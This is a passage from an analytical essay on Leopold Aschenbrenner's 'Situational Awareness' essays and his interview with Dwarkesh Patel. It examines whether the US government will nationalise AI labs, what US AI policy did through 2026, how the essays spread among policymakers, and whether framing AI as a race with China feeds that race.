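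He also thinks that nationalisation is irreversible and that the government should wait until it knows how fast AI is moving. History partly supports him. The federal government took over the railways in December 1917 and gave them back in March 1920. It kept control of nuclear technology much longer, as Congress created a government monopoly in 1946, allowed private reactors in 1954 and let companies own nuclear fuel only in 1964. A more recent sign is the stakes the government now holds in 40 companies, which Klaassen (2026) describes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* as bids for control with no exit strategy.

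Aschenbrenner replies that nobody will nationalise before it is clear what is happening, and that the government is more likely to act late than early. But in the essay he says that earlier is better, since officials need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation. On his timetable, an intelligence explosion starts in 2028 or 2029, so a government that wants two years to prepare would have to act in 2026 or 2027, before anyone can be sure that the explosion is coming.

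Merging the laboratories could also slow them down. Patel says that at least three teams would be training large models in their own ways, and that someone would have to choose among them. Aschenbrenner points to Google, which combined its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind. Google announced the merger of the two groups, which already had the same owner, in April 2023 and released Gemini, their first big joint model, eight months later.

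The gain from merging laboratories is easy to overestimate. If three equal laboratories pooled their chips, they would have three times the computing power of each one, equivalent to about one year of progress in algorithms. If confusion from the merger delayed work by a year, it would cancel that gain. The laboratories would also stop trying different approaches, and competition between approaches may be part of why American AI has moved so fast.

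Both men cite Operation Warp Speed to support their positions. Patel calls it the only part of the American response to COVID that worked, and says it worked because private companies led it. Aschenbrenner stresses the government's large advance orders but agrees that companies would play the leading role in an AGI project.

Patel and Aschenbrenner disagree about less by the end of the interview. Patel can accept officials having to approve each large training run, as long as several companies go on competing. He would accept more government control only if AI could replace a researcher like Alec Radford and no other obstacle to superintelligence remained. Aschenbrenner agrees that it is too early to nationalise anything. Both see a use for the companies' responsible scaling policies, which are promises to add safeguards when models reach certain levels of danger, because the tests behind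 them would show which situation they are in. They still disagree about who should have the final word in a crisis. Aschenbrenner asks more than once whether Patel would really leave it to Dario Amodei to launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centres.

### Later arguments

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the same question more systematically. A single project would give spies fewer targets and end racing among Western companies, but it would also bring more bureaucracy and probably less innovation. Its effect on China is unclear. If it sped up American progress, the larger lead might leave room to slow down, or it might frighten Beijing into speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but they are unsure enough to recommend improving both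 kinds of outcome rather than pushing for either. In 2026 Forethought also published unfinished work, *The International AGI Project Series*, on a project run jointly by several governments, which would spread control further than the American-led coalition Aschenbrenner has in mind.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis dispute the prediction more than the recommendation. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024) they argue that the government doesn't need to take over the laboratories, because it can get what it wants by combining smaller powers, such as security rules, oversight of research and limits on who may use a model. It would take full ownership only as a last resort, since total nationalisation would be expensive, legally difficult and likely to damage the companies whose success the government depends on. They expect the government to gain control gradually,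 which makes it hard to identify the point at which it has taken over.

By 2026 nationalisation also had supporters who cared little about racing China. In August the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should take over the two leading companies if investors abandoned them. They wanted models that serve democratic values instead of profits. In October Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. That is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about chief executives, though it comes from the left.

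### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the programme that sounds most like the Project. The order's opening refers to "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. According to Executive Gov, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

The Genesis Mission, though, is a national effort to speed up science with AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, train models for scientific work and link them to robotic laboratories that run experiments. The department also had to list the computers it could use and, within 120 days, catalogue suitable datasets, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project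 Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports. The hoped-for results include new materials, semiconductors and energy technologies.

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for it, less than Aschenbrenner's estimate of the cost of the 2022 GPT-4 cluster. None of this money pays for a training cluster on the scale of the companies' own, and the order does not take over any laboratory or combine the staff of different laboratories. Genesis shows that officials can invoke the Manhattan Project without committing much money or taking over laboratories. It makes the government a large user of AI in science but gives very little evidence about who will control AGI.

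### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 came closer to the compulsion Aschenbrenner mentions. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

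When Anthropic did not give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, which the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law.

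The government threatened to take the technology by force and then stopped buying it, which is nearly the opposite of nationalisation. Dubach found that by late May the government had not used the Defense Production Act for anything like the Project.

Both sides of the 2024 debate can cite the episode. Aschenbrenner had objected to private executives having a veto over national defence, and here an executive exercised one. A court also restrained the executive branch, at least for a time, as he had said courts would. But Patel feared a president with AI that nobody else could withhold, and the company was able to withhold its AI only because it was separate from the state. In a merged project, the Pentagon would have been giving an order to its own staff.

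### Testing before release

In 2026, the administration's general policy was to ask AI companies to cooperate rather than compel them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It also asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein analysed the order for Lawfare in "AI Governance by Phone Call".

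In September the heads of the large technology companies signed a voluntary self-regulation accord. Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers ordinary AI, so officials who use it do not necessarily share Aschenbrenner's expectations.

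The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October only partly fits Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the prediction. But Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a body that will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, which is quite different from a project led by a general to build a computing cluster.

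VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or the legal authority, so outsiders can't judge how often this happens or whether a company could have refused.

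### The request to pause code-breaking research

The NSA's interest became public in December 2026 because of cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the agency that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the underlying mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

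In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. The companies did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports of a request and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

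It therefore remains unclear whether the agency asked for a pause, but the statement confirms close cooperation. An AI that could break the internet's encryption closely resembles the alarming demonstration that Aschenbrenner expected would get the government involved. The government did get involved, and the secret held for months, but the companies kept their models and researchers and announced their own security measures. Their silence about methods resembles the decision by Fermi and other scientists in 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, not to publish his graphite measurements.

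### How to recognise the Project

Aschenbrenner's own account supplies most of the signs to look for.

| What he expected by 2027 or 2028 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials openly ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Yes, beginning with a congressional commission in 2024 |
| The leading laboratories merge | No |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No |
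| A coalition of democracies pools its efforts | No |
| The core researchers move to a secure government site | No public sign of it |

None of the deadlines has passed, and Aschenbrenner did not expect much before the end of 2026, but so far events fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than his. They also resemble the arrangement Patel said he could live with, in which companies keep competing and talk to the White House before taking a big step. Patel imagined companies having that conversation before a training run, but in 2026 they have it mainly before a release, when the model already exists and may have been doing research inside the company for months.

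The prediction is vague enough to be hard to disprove. If "some form of government AGI project" includes any close involvement by the security agencies, the NSA's work with the laboratories may already qualify. But Patel never denied that the government would be involved, and Aschenbrenner predicts much more than inspections in his essay.

By a stricter test, the Project will have begun when a government official, rather than a chief executive, decides whether the most capable American model is trained further and what it is used for, and when the government controls access to the weights. This could happen by contract, by statute or under the Defense Production Act, with the researchers still on a company's payroll. Some of the evidence would be hard to hide. Congress would have to approve very large sums, several hundred well-known researchers would need clearances and would stop publishing,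 and rival companies would start sharing chips. A legal order to halt or redirect a training run would be enough by itself to show that the government had taken control, provided the company could not refuse it.

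## How the interview and the essays spread

Some American officials now talk about AI much as Aschenbrenner did in 2024, but he may not be the reason. By then, officials had been describing AI as a race with China for years, and many AI researchers already expected superintelligence.

### The race before the essays

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Putin's view had become commonplace in the world's capitals and that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI plans. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already studying the language of an AI race in November 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they found that people were using it more and more, sometimes about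 weapons but also about AI in general. They thought this growing use partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were setting ambitious goals.

The US Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". One of the report's two parts is titled "Winning the Technology Competition". The commission wanted civilian spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

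By September 2022, a two-generation lead in the most advanced chips no longer seemed enough. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions came 20 months before the interview and remain one of the most important American measures in the contest with China.

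These officials wanted better weapons, stronger companies and secure supplies. They were not planning for superintelligence, which concerned a different group of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. The investor Ian Hogarth predicted in a 2018 essay, "AI Nationalism", that progress in AI would start an arms race and lead states to protect their national champions. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

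Aschenbrenner combined the two lines of thought and attached dates to them. It is doubtful how much of this was his own. A specialist in AI governance told Fortune for an October 2025 profile that the essays were a big achievement but that their content was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former flatmate, said they crystallised what many researchers had felt. A former OpenAI employee remembered him previewing the themes in a talk to the whole company. In June 2024, Axios had similarly described the series as a synthesis of conversations at the top of Silicon Valley.

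Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about how far Washington had already adopted the race framing. Patel suggested on air that officials were busy with other questions, such as the power of big technology companies and discrimination by algorithms. Mowshowitz replied that Patel was underselling the feeling that America must win. He wrote that both political parties agreed on beating China and applied this to AI without any idea of the stakes. If he is right, a politician's talk of winning the AI race is not evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence. Better evidence would be talk of AGI by a certain date, a Manhattan Project to build it, or spies stealing model weights.

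### How the argument travelled

The interview and the essays drew attention to each other. On podcast apps, the episode is titled *China/US Super Intelligence Race, 2027 AGI, & The Return of History* (2024), which mentions China before AGI, and Patel's description mentions a "trillion dollar nationalized cluster" and Chinese espionage. The essays' full title, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, mentions none of these subjects. Dubach quotes the interview's opening line, in which Aschenbrenner says the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

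The first long responses came from people who already followed AI closely. Mowshowitz published a post of quotations from the essays, then a separate commentary on the episode. He planned a third post on the whole argument and other people's reactions to it. He disagreed with Aschenbrenner but thanked him for setting out his beliefs in enough detail for others to dispute. On AI risk forums, some readers called the series excellent, while others worried that it would be the first thing national security officials read about superintelligence.

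Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and friend of Aschenbrenner who had worked with him at OpenAI, expected national security officials to take the essays seriously. In a blog post that month, Aaronson called the series one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read and said he could hardly imagine anyone in the national security establishment reading it without terror. He later told Fortune he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read it and demand action. He did not say he knew of any general who had done so.

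The general press focused on the technology and the money. Axios listed ten points from the essays, six about the pace of AI progress and one about revenue. Only two were about national security: the coming leak of secrets to China, and superintelligence as America's most important defence project. Axios left out alignment and the proposed deal with China. On 2 August Kannegieter answered the essays in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He brought their argument to specialists in that field, but thought their forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

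The series drew more attention in September. Late in the month, six weeks before the election, Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media. She held no office, then or later, but her post shows that the argument had reached the family of the next president. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a newsletter article written that week to argue for cooperation with China, says the series had taken the "AI policy bubble by storm". On 30 September Aschenbrenner discussed the series at Stanford with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

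The influence of the essays and of Aschenbrenner's private meetings is harder to assess. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around, and that by 2025 he was holding private discussions with technology executives, investors and policymakers. It names none of the officials. Its reporter spoke to more than a dozen people, described as friends, former colleagues, acquaintances, investors and Silicon Valley insiders. They could say that he had meetings in Washington, but not what anyone there did afterwards.

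Audience figures would not be enough to determine how much the interview helped spread the argument. YouTube shows view counts, but a viewer may have left after a few minutes, and Apple publishes no play counts for single episodes. Patel also posted a transcript. Most of the argument appears in both the interview and the essays, so someone who repeats it could have got it from either.

Material found only in the interview is easier to trace. Mowshowitz quoted at length the allegation about OpenAI's bidding war between governments, and Fortune used the interview for Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. By contrast, Axios, Kannegieter and Ivanka Trump responded to the essays. The interview seems to have made Aschenbrenner known as a person and introduced his followers to the argument, while people in policy mostly worked from the essays.

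### Did it change what governments and companies did?

Possible cases of Aschenbrenner's influence fall into three categories. A case is documented if the people responsible credit him. It is plausible if they took up something distinctive of his after he published it and could easily have got it from him. It is a parallel development if they held the view earlier or had another source for it.

Aschenbrenner's influence on the policy debate is documented, but the evidence that he changed anyone's policy is much weaker. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with his manifesto. The New Atlantis built the first part of a series on AI around his argument in early 2025. Several of the papers on racing and centralisation discussed above were written in response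 to him.

#### The commission's Manhattan Project

The best candidate for a policy proposal influenced by the essays is a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members advise Congress. On 19 November 2024, five and a half months after the essays appeared, the commission made its first request in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), which was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges a supplier to fill those orders before any others.

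This resembles Aschenbrenner's Project closely, down to the use of contracts. The Washington Times (2024) reported it as the commission's top recommendation.

The supporting chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), does not explain where the idea came from. It covers AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and draws on a hearing held in February 2024, four months before the essays. On AI it discusses chips, cloud computing, models and data, and concludes that the US leads in most of them. The notes to its discussion of chips and cloud computing cite newspapers, think tanks and company documents, but not Aschenbrenner. AGI comes up only in the recommendation, which has no notes and looks like a late addition by someone who already wanted it.

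That person was probably Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been a national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. In an Axios interview, *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025), he describes what he told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table". He argues that everyone is heading toward AGI and that the US has to be the first mover. He doesn't mention Aschenbrenner.

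The wording shows no sign of copying either. The commission defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence than to his drop-in remote worker. The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a model that never existed, and a careful reader of his essays would be unlikely to make that mistake. The commission could also have found the Manhattan Project analogy elsewhere. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology.

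It is plausible, but not established, that the essays influenced the proposal. A commissioner who followed AI policy in the summer of 2024 would very likely have come across them, and no official body had proposed a crash programme for AGI before they were published. But Kuiken could also have reached the idea through Schumer's meetings with AI executives in 2023.

#### The heads of the laboratories

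Sam Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, seven weeks after the essays. He wrote that there were only two possible futures, one shaped by a democratic vision of AI and the other by an authoritarian one. He wanted American companies to build far more data centres and power stations, and to stop hackers from stealing model weights. All of this is in Aschenbrenner's series too. But OpenAI had published its own proposals for protecting weights on 3 May, a month before the series, and Altman had been trying to raise money for chips and power since at least the start of the year. His position developed in parallel with Aschenbrenner's, though both men may have drawn on the same discussions inside OpenAI.

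Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, comes closer. Amodei proposes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, grows quickly and keeps advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, as Aschenbrenner had done four months earlier.

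However, Amodei credits the strategy in a footnote to a forthcoming RAND paper, titled "entente strategy," that sets out roughly the same plan. He had also told the Senate in July 2023 that the US needed to secure its AI supply chain to keep its lead. His chief of staff, Avital Balwit, had worked with Aschenbrenner at the Future Fund and was engaged to him by the time of Fortune's profile, so ideas could have moved in either direction. The comparison with Atoms for Peace makes it plausible that the essays had some influence on Amodei, but he held his general position before they were published.

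#### The companies' advice to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its new AI plan should contain and received more than 10,000 responses. In its March submission, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" just as American companies approached AGI. It asked for protection from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, and more infrastructure. The 2030 date comes from China's 2017 AI plan. DeepSeek's R1, released two months before the submission, gave OpenAI a more recent reason for alarm than anything in the essays.

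Anthropic's submission reads more like Aschenbrenner. In it, the company forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, and called for closer contact between laboratories and intelligence agencies to protect against spies. But Anthropic took its description of powerful AI from Amodei's essay, and its staff had expected rapid progress since its founding in 2021. Both submissions seem to have developed independently of Aschenbrenner's work, and the companies had commercial reasons to ask for most of these things.

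In January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a data-centre venture, with OpenAI and its partners. The New Atlantis calls it a step towards Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project, and notes that its planned $500 billion over four years is roughly $100 billion a year, a share of GDP comparable to the original project's at its peak. But the money was to come from private investors, and The Information had reported in March 2024, three months before the interview, that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer with the same name.

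#### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens by saying that the US is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the space race. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy.

Despite its title, the plan describes a different race from Aschenbrenner's. In the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" wins, because it will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. A country builds this lead by selling chips and models to as many other countries as possible. The lead would grow over years with no set end, whereas Aschenbrenner's race ends within months of an intelligence explosion.

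At least two of the people behind the plan had doubts about his argument. Dean Ball, who drafted much of it as a White House adviser, discusses the series in his newsletter. In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* he leans against using nuclear weapons or the Manhattan Project as a guide to AGI, though he allows that the cost of the clusters might make a better parallel. David Sacks, who signed the plan with Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, wrote a few weeks after its release that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He pointed out that several companies had models of similar quality and none was pulling away from the others.

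The Action Plan therefore developed in parallel with the essays. At least one of its drafters knew the essays, but the plan leaves out their central claim. Its language of dominance goes back to an order Trump signed in his first week in office and, before that, to the 2021 commission.

#### Congress

Two congressional hearings in 2025 also count as parallel developments. In May the Senate Commerce Committee held one called "Winning the AI Race", with Altman among the witnesses. The discussion was mostly about chips, electricity, permits and the danger of too much regulation. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. In June the House committee on China heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. That hearing did discuss very powerful systems and the possible loss of control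 over them, but Clark had worked on AI policy for years and knew about both subjects independently of Aschenbrenner.

There is better evidence that another text reached the top of the government. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's scenario of an American and Chinese race to superintelligence. A similar statement from a serving official about *Situational Awareness* would be stronger evidence than Fortune's anonymous accounts of who was sharing it.

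### What officials took up and what they left out

Even where Aschenbrenner may have had some influence, officials adopted only part of his programme.

| Aschenbrenner's advice | Commission, November 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat China to superintelligence | Acquire AGI first | Lead in AI generally |
| Build power stations and clusters in the US | Money and priority for AI suppliers | Faster permits, a larger grid, more power |
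| Put the government in charge | Contracts with companies | Companies lead |
| Lock down the laboratories | Nothing in the AGI proposal | Work with companies against hackers and disloyal staff |
| Keep the best methods secret | Nothing | Encourage open-weight models |
| Use the lead to make AI safe | Nothing | Fund some research on understanding and controlling AI |
| Offer China a deal once ahead | Nothing | Nothing |

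The commission did address espionage in its fifth recommendation, which would bar Chinese investors from the boards of American technology start-ups, partly because a board seat gives access to sensitive information. But this ban would not protect a laboratory from hackers or from spies on its staff, which were Aschenbrenner's main concerns.

Competition with China, construction and energy had supporters who did not need to believe in superintelligence. Technology companies wanted faster permits, gas producers wanted customers, and members of both parties wanted to be seen opposing China. Secrecy had few such backers because it costs companies money and slows their research. Encouraging open-weight models directly conflicts with secrecy, since the Chinese military can use them too.

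Dubach found in a May 2026 review that the US government had ignored or reversed most of Aschenbrenner's political advice, including on export controls and computing clusters in the Gulf. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Aschenbrenner had come to guide Washington's AI policy.

The omissions change the effect of the remaining advice. A government that speeds up construction without protecting the results is paying for research that its rival may get for free. As for safety, when Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he first said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. He then agreed that there were risks along the way and said the country would have to confront them.

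Aaronson had come to fear this kind of selective reading. He told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's message had reached Washington just as people who wanted to speed up AI were gaining power there, including Sacks, Kratsios and the investor Marc Andreessen. Even if Aschenbrenner did not believe in acceleration at all costs, Aaronson said, "his essay will be used by people who do."

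## Whether the race framing feeds the race

Aaronson feared that people who already wanted a race would use Aschenbrenner's essays to justify one. Other critics fear that such writing could itself start a race. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, so two governments that believe this about each other will end up racing.

### Treating AGI as a matter of survival

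In the study of international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Someone with authority, such as a president or a respected scientist, declares the threat. If the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject, such as war, secrecy or detention without trial.

The number of deaths alone does not decide what people treat as a security threat. Gideon Futerman, Katzke's co-author on *The Manhattan Trap*, gives an example in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). If a country builds a coal power station near its border and the smoke kills ten people a year in the country next door, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the power station. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour would seriously consider bombing the launch site. The comparison is a little unfair,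 because a missile also shows hostile intent and may be the first of many.

Futerman relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat something as a threat to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that these attempts failed when the great powers came to see the issue as a contest between nations. Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner encourages them to see AGI that way. By his count, the essays use the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. They use "existential" seven times, three times to describe the race with China and only once clearly to mean the danger of AGI to humanity.

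Word counts are weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner devotes a whole essay to controlling superintelligence. Futerman makes a better point about Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for safety. Officials would have built that lead by arguing that the nation's survival depended on winning, and they would then have to persuade the same security agencies that the country could safely slow down.

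The alternative also has a mixed record. Sears counts biological weapons among the partial successes, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme, which is the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner expects.

### How the belief could become true

The argument has four steps. Americans come to believe that China is racing to AGI. The US government restricts China's access to technology and speeds up its own work. China's leaders conclude that they must respond in kind. Both countries then drop safety work that would slow them down, and the original belief becomes true.

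The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman invented for their trust dilemma show how this could happen. If each country is sure that the other will race, both race and so confirm each other's fears.

With those payoffs, the United States should race only if it puts the chance of Chinese restraint below one in nine. That threshold depends on the prize for racing while China holds back, here 2. If the prize is worth *x*, the threshold is 1/(11 − *x*), so a prize of 9 raises it to one in two. Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's account will expect less restraint from China and put a higher value on winning, and each change makes racing look better.

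Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made the fullest case against the race framing in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the race story. He says the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He grants that AI might one day give whoever leads in it a lasting advantage, but he fears that the pressure to be first will lead people to ignore risks, a danger he and Cave described in 2018.

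He also points out that people can support a race without believing in superintelligence. Some officials want to win because they expect a decisive weapon, while others consider that a fantasy but want their country to stay ahead in an important industry. Because both groups can back many of the same policies, the framing has more influence than the number of believers in AGI would suggest. These different motives also make deterrence harder, because the two governments may not agree on what they are competing for.

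The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence that China is racing to build AGI in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the day the US-China commission proposed its Manhattan Project. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the commission's 793-page report to support this. He objects that the commission asked for a wartime effort without showing that there was an opponent, though he does not claim that China is definitely not racing.

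### The replies

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his account is mainly descriptive. In his view, if superintelligence will decide national power, each government will eventually realise this, whether or not anyone writes an essay about it. But The New Atlantis notes that he "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project. Governments can also read his forecast and act on it, so Futerman calls the essays "performative" and thinks the Project is unlikely unless people campaign for it.

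Aschenbrenner also says he would have kept quiet if the labs had been secure. Since he thinks Chinese spies can already learn what the labs know, silence would mostly have kept Americans uninformed. This is a good reason to warn people about security, but the warning does not require telling them that America must win. A few days before the interview, RAND had made a detailed case for protecting model weights without describing a race for survival. Futerman agrees that better cybersecurity would help and thinks governments can provide it through ordinary politics.

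Others reply that the incentives to race exist whatever anyone says. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and would keep building larger models even if nobody mentioned China. Governments may also react more strongly to what AI does than to what people write about it. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government later told the New York Times that the match had been a kind of "Sputnik moment", and China published its national AI plan in 2017.

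The essayist Gwern expects something similar with AGI. In a reply to Lovely, Gwern cites the physicist Steve Hsu, who talked to Chinese officials, investors and researchers in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an arms race among them, partly because they were confident that China could catch up within a few years of anyone else's success. Gwern infers that an American AGI would start the Chinese race, and asks what the United States would do with its lead of a year or two. If Gwern is right, keeping quiet would only postpone a Chinese race until the first convincing demonstration, and hurrying to build AGI would make that demonstration come sooner.

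A warning can also lead people to take precautions. The New Atlantis defends Aschenbrenner on these grounds, citing the maxim "forewarned is forearmed" and arguing that even an unlikely danger may deserve attention. But Washington took up his advice on building and mostly left out his advice on secrecy and safety.

### From American policy to Chinese policy

The first step of the argument is well supported, but the events it describes mostly happened before 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the American fear of losing an AI race back to China's 2017 plan. That same year, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official concluded that this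 was a sales pitch.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Transformer reports that concern about AGI was part of the reason for the chip controls of October 2022, though officials at the time spoke mainly about military uses. But American policy has not hardened steadily since then, and the government has not acted as if it were convinced that it was in a race for survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to the repeated loosening of the controls, including the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

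China has responded to US actions. In July 2023, nine months after the United States restricted chip exports to it, China announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Grace Werner warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that a us-versus-them framing gives China a reason to join the race. These measures fit that pattern, but China was responding to an actual embargo, and it had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips for years.

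There is much less evidence that American words changed Chinese policy. No Chinese official is known to have cited Aschenbrenner's essays, or the commission's Manhattan Project, as a reason for a decision. The best example concerns Trump's AI Action Plan, which came out just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one second-hand story, but it describes the mechanism that the critics fear.

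The warning about an "intelligence explosion" in the party journal Qiushi is some evidence against the idea that the race framing feeds the race. It treats AI as a shared danger, which is how Futerman wants governments to treat it. If American talk of superintelligence contributed to the warning, it did not simply make China want to win too.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable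 and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

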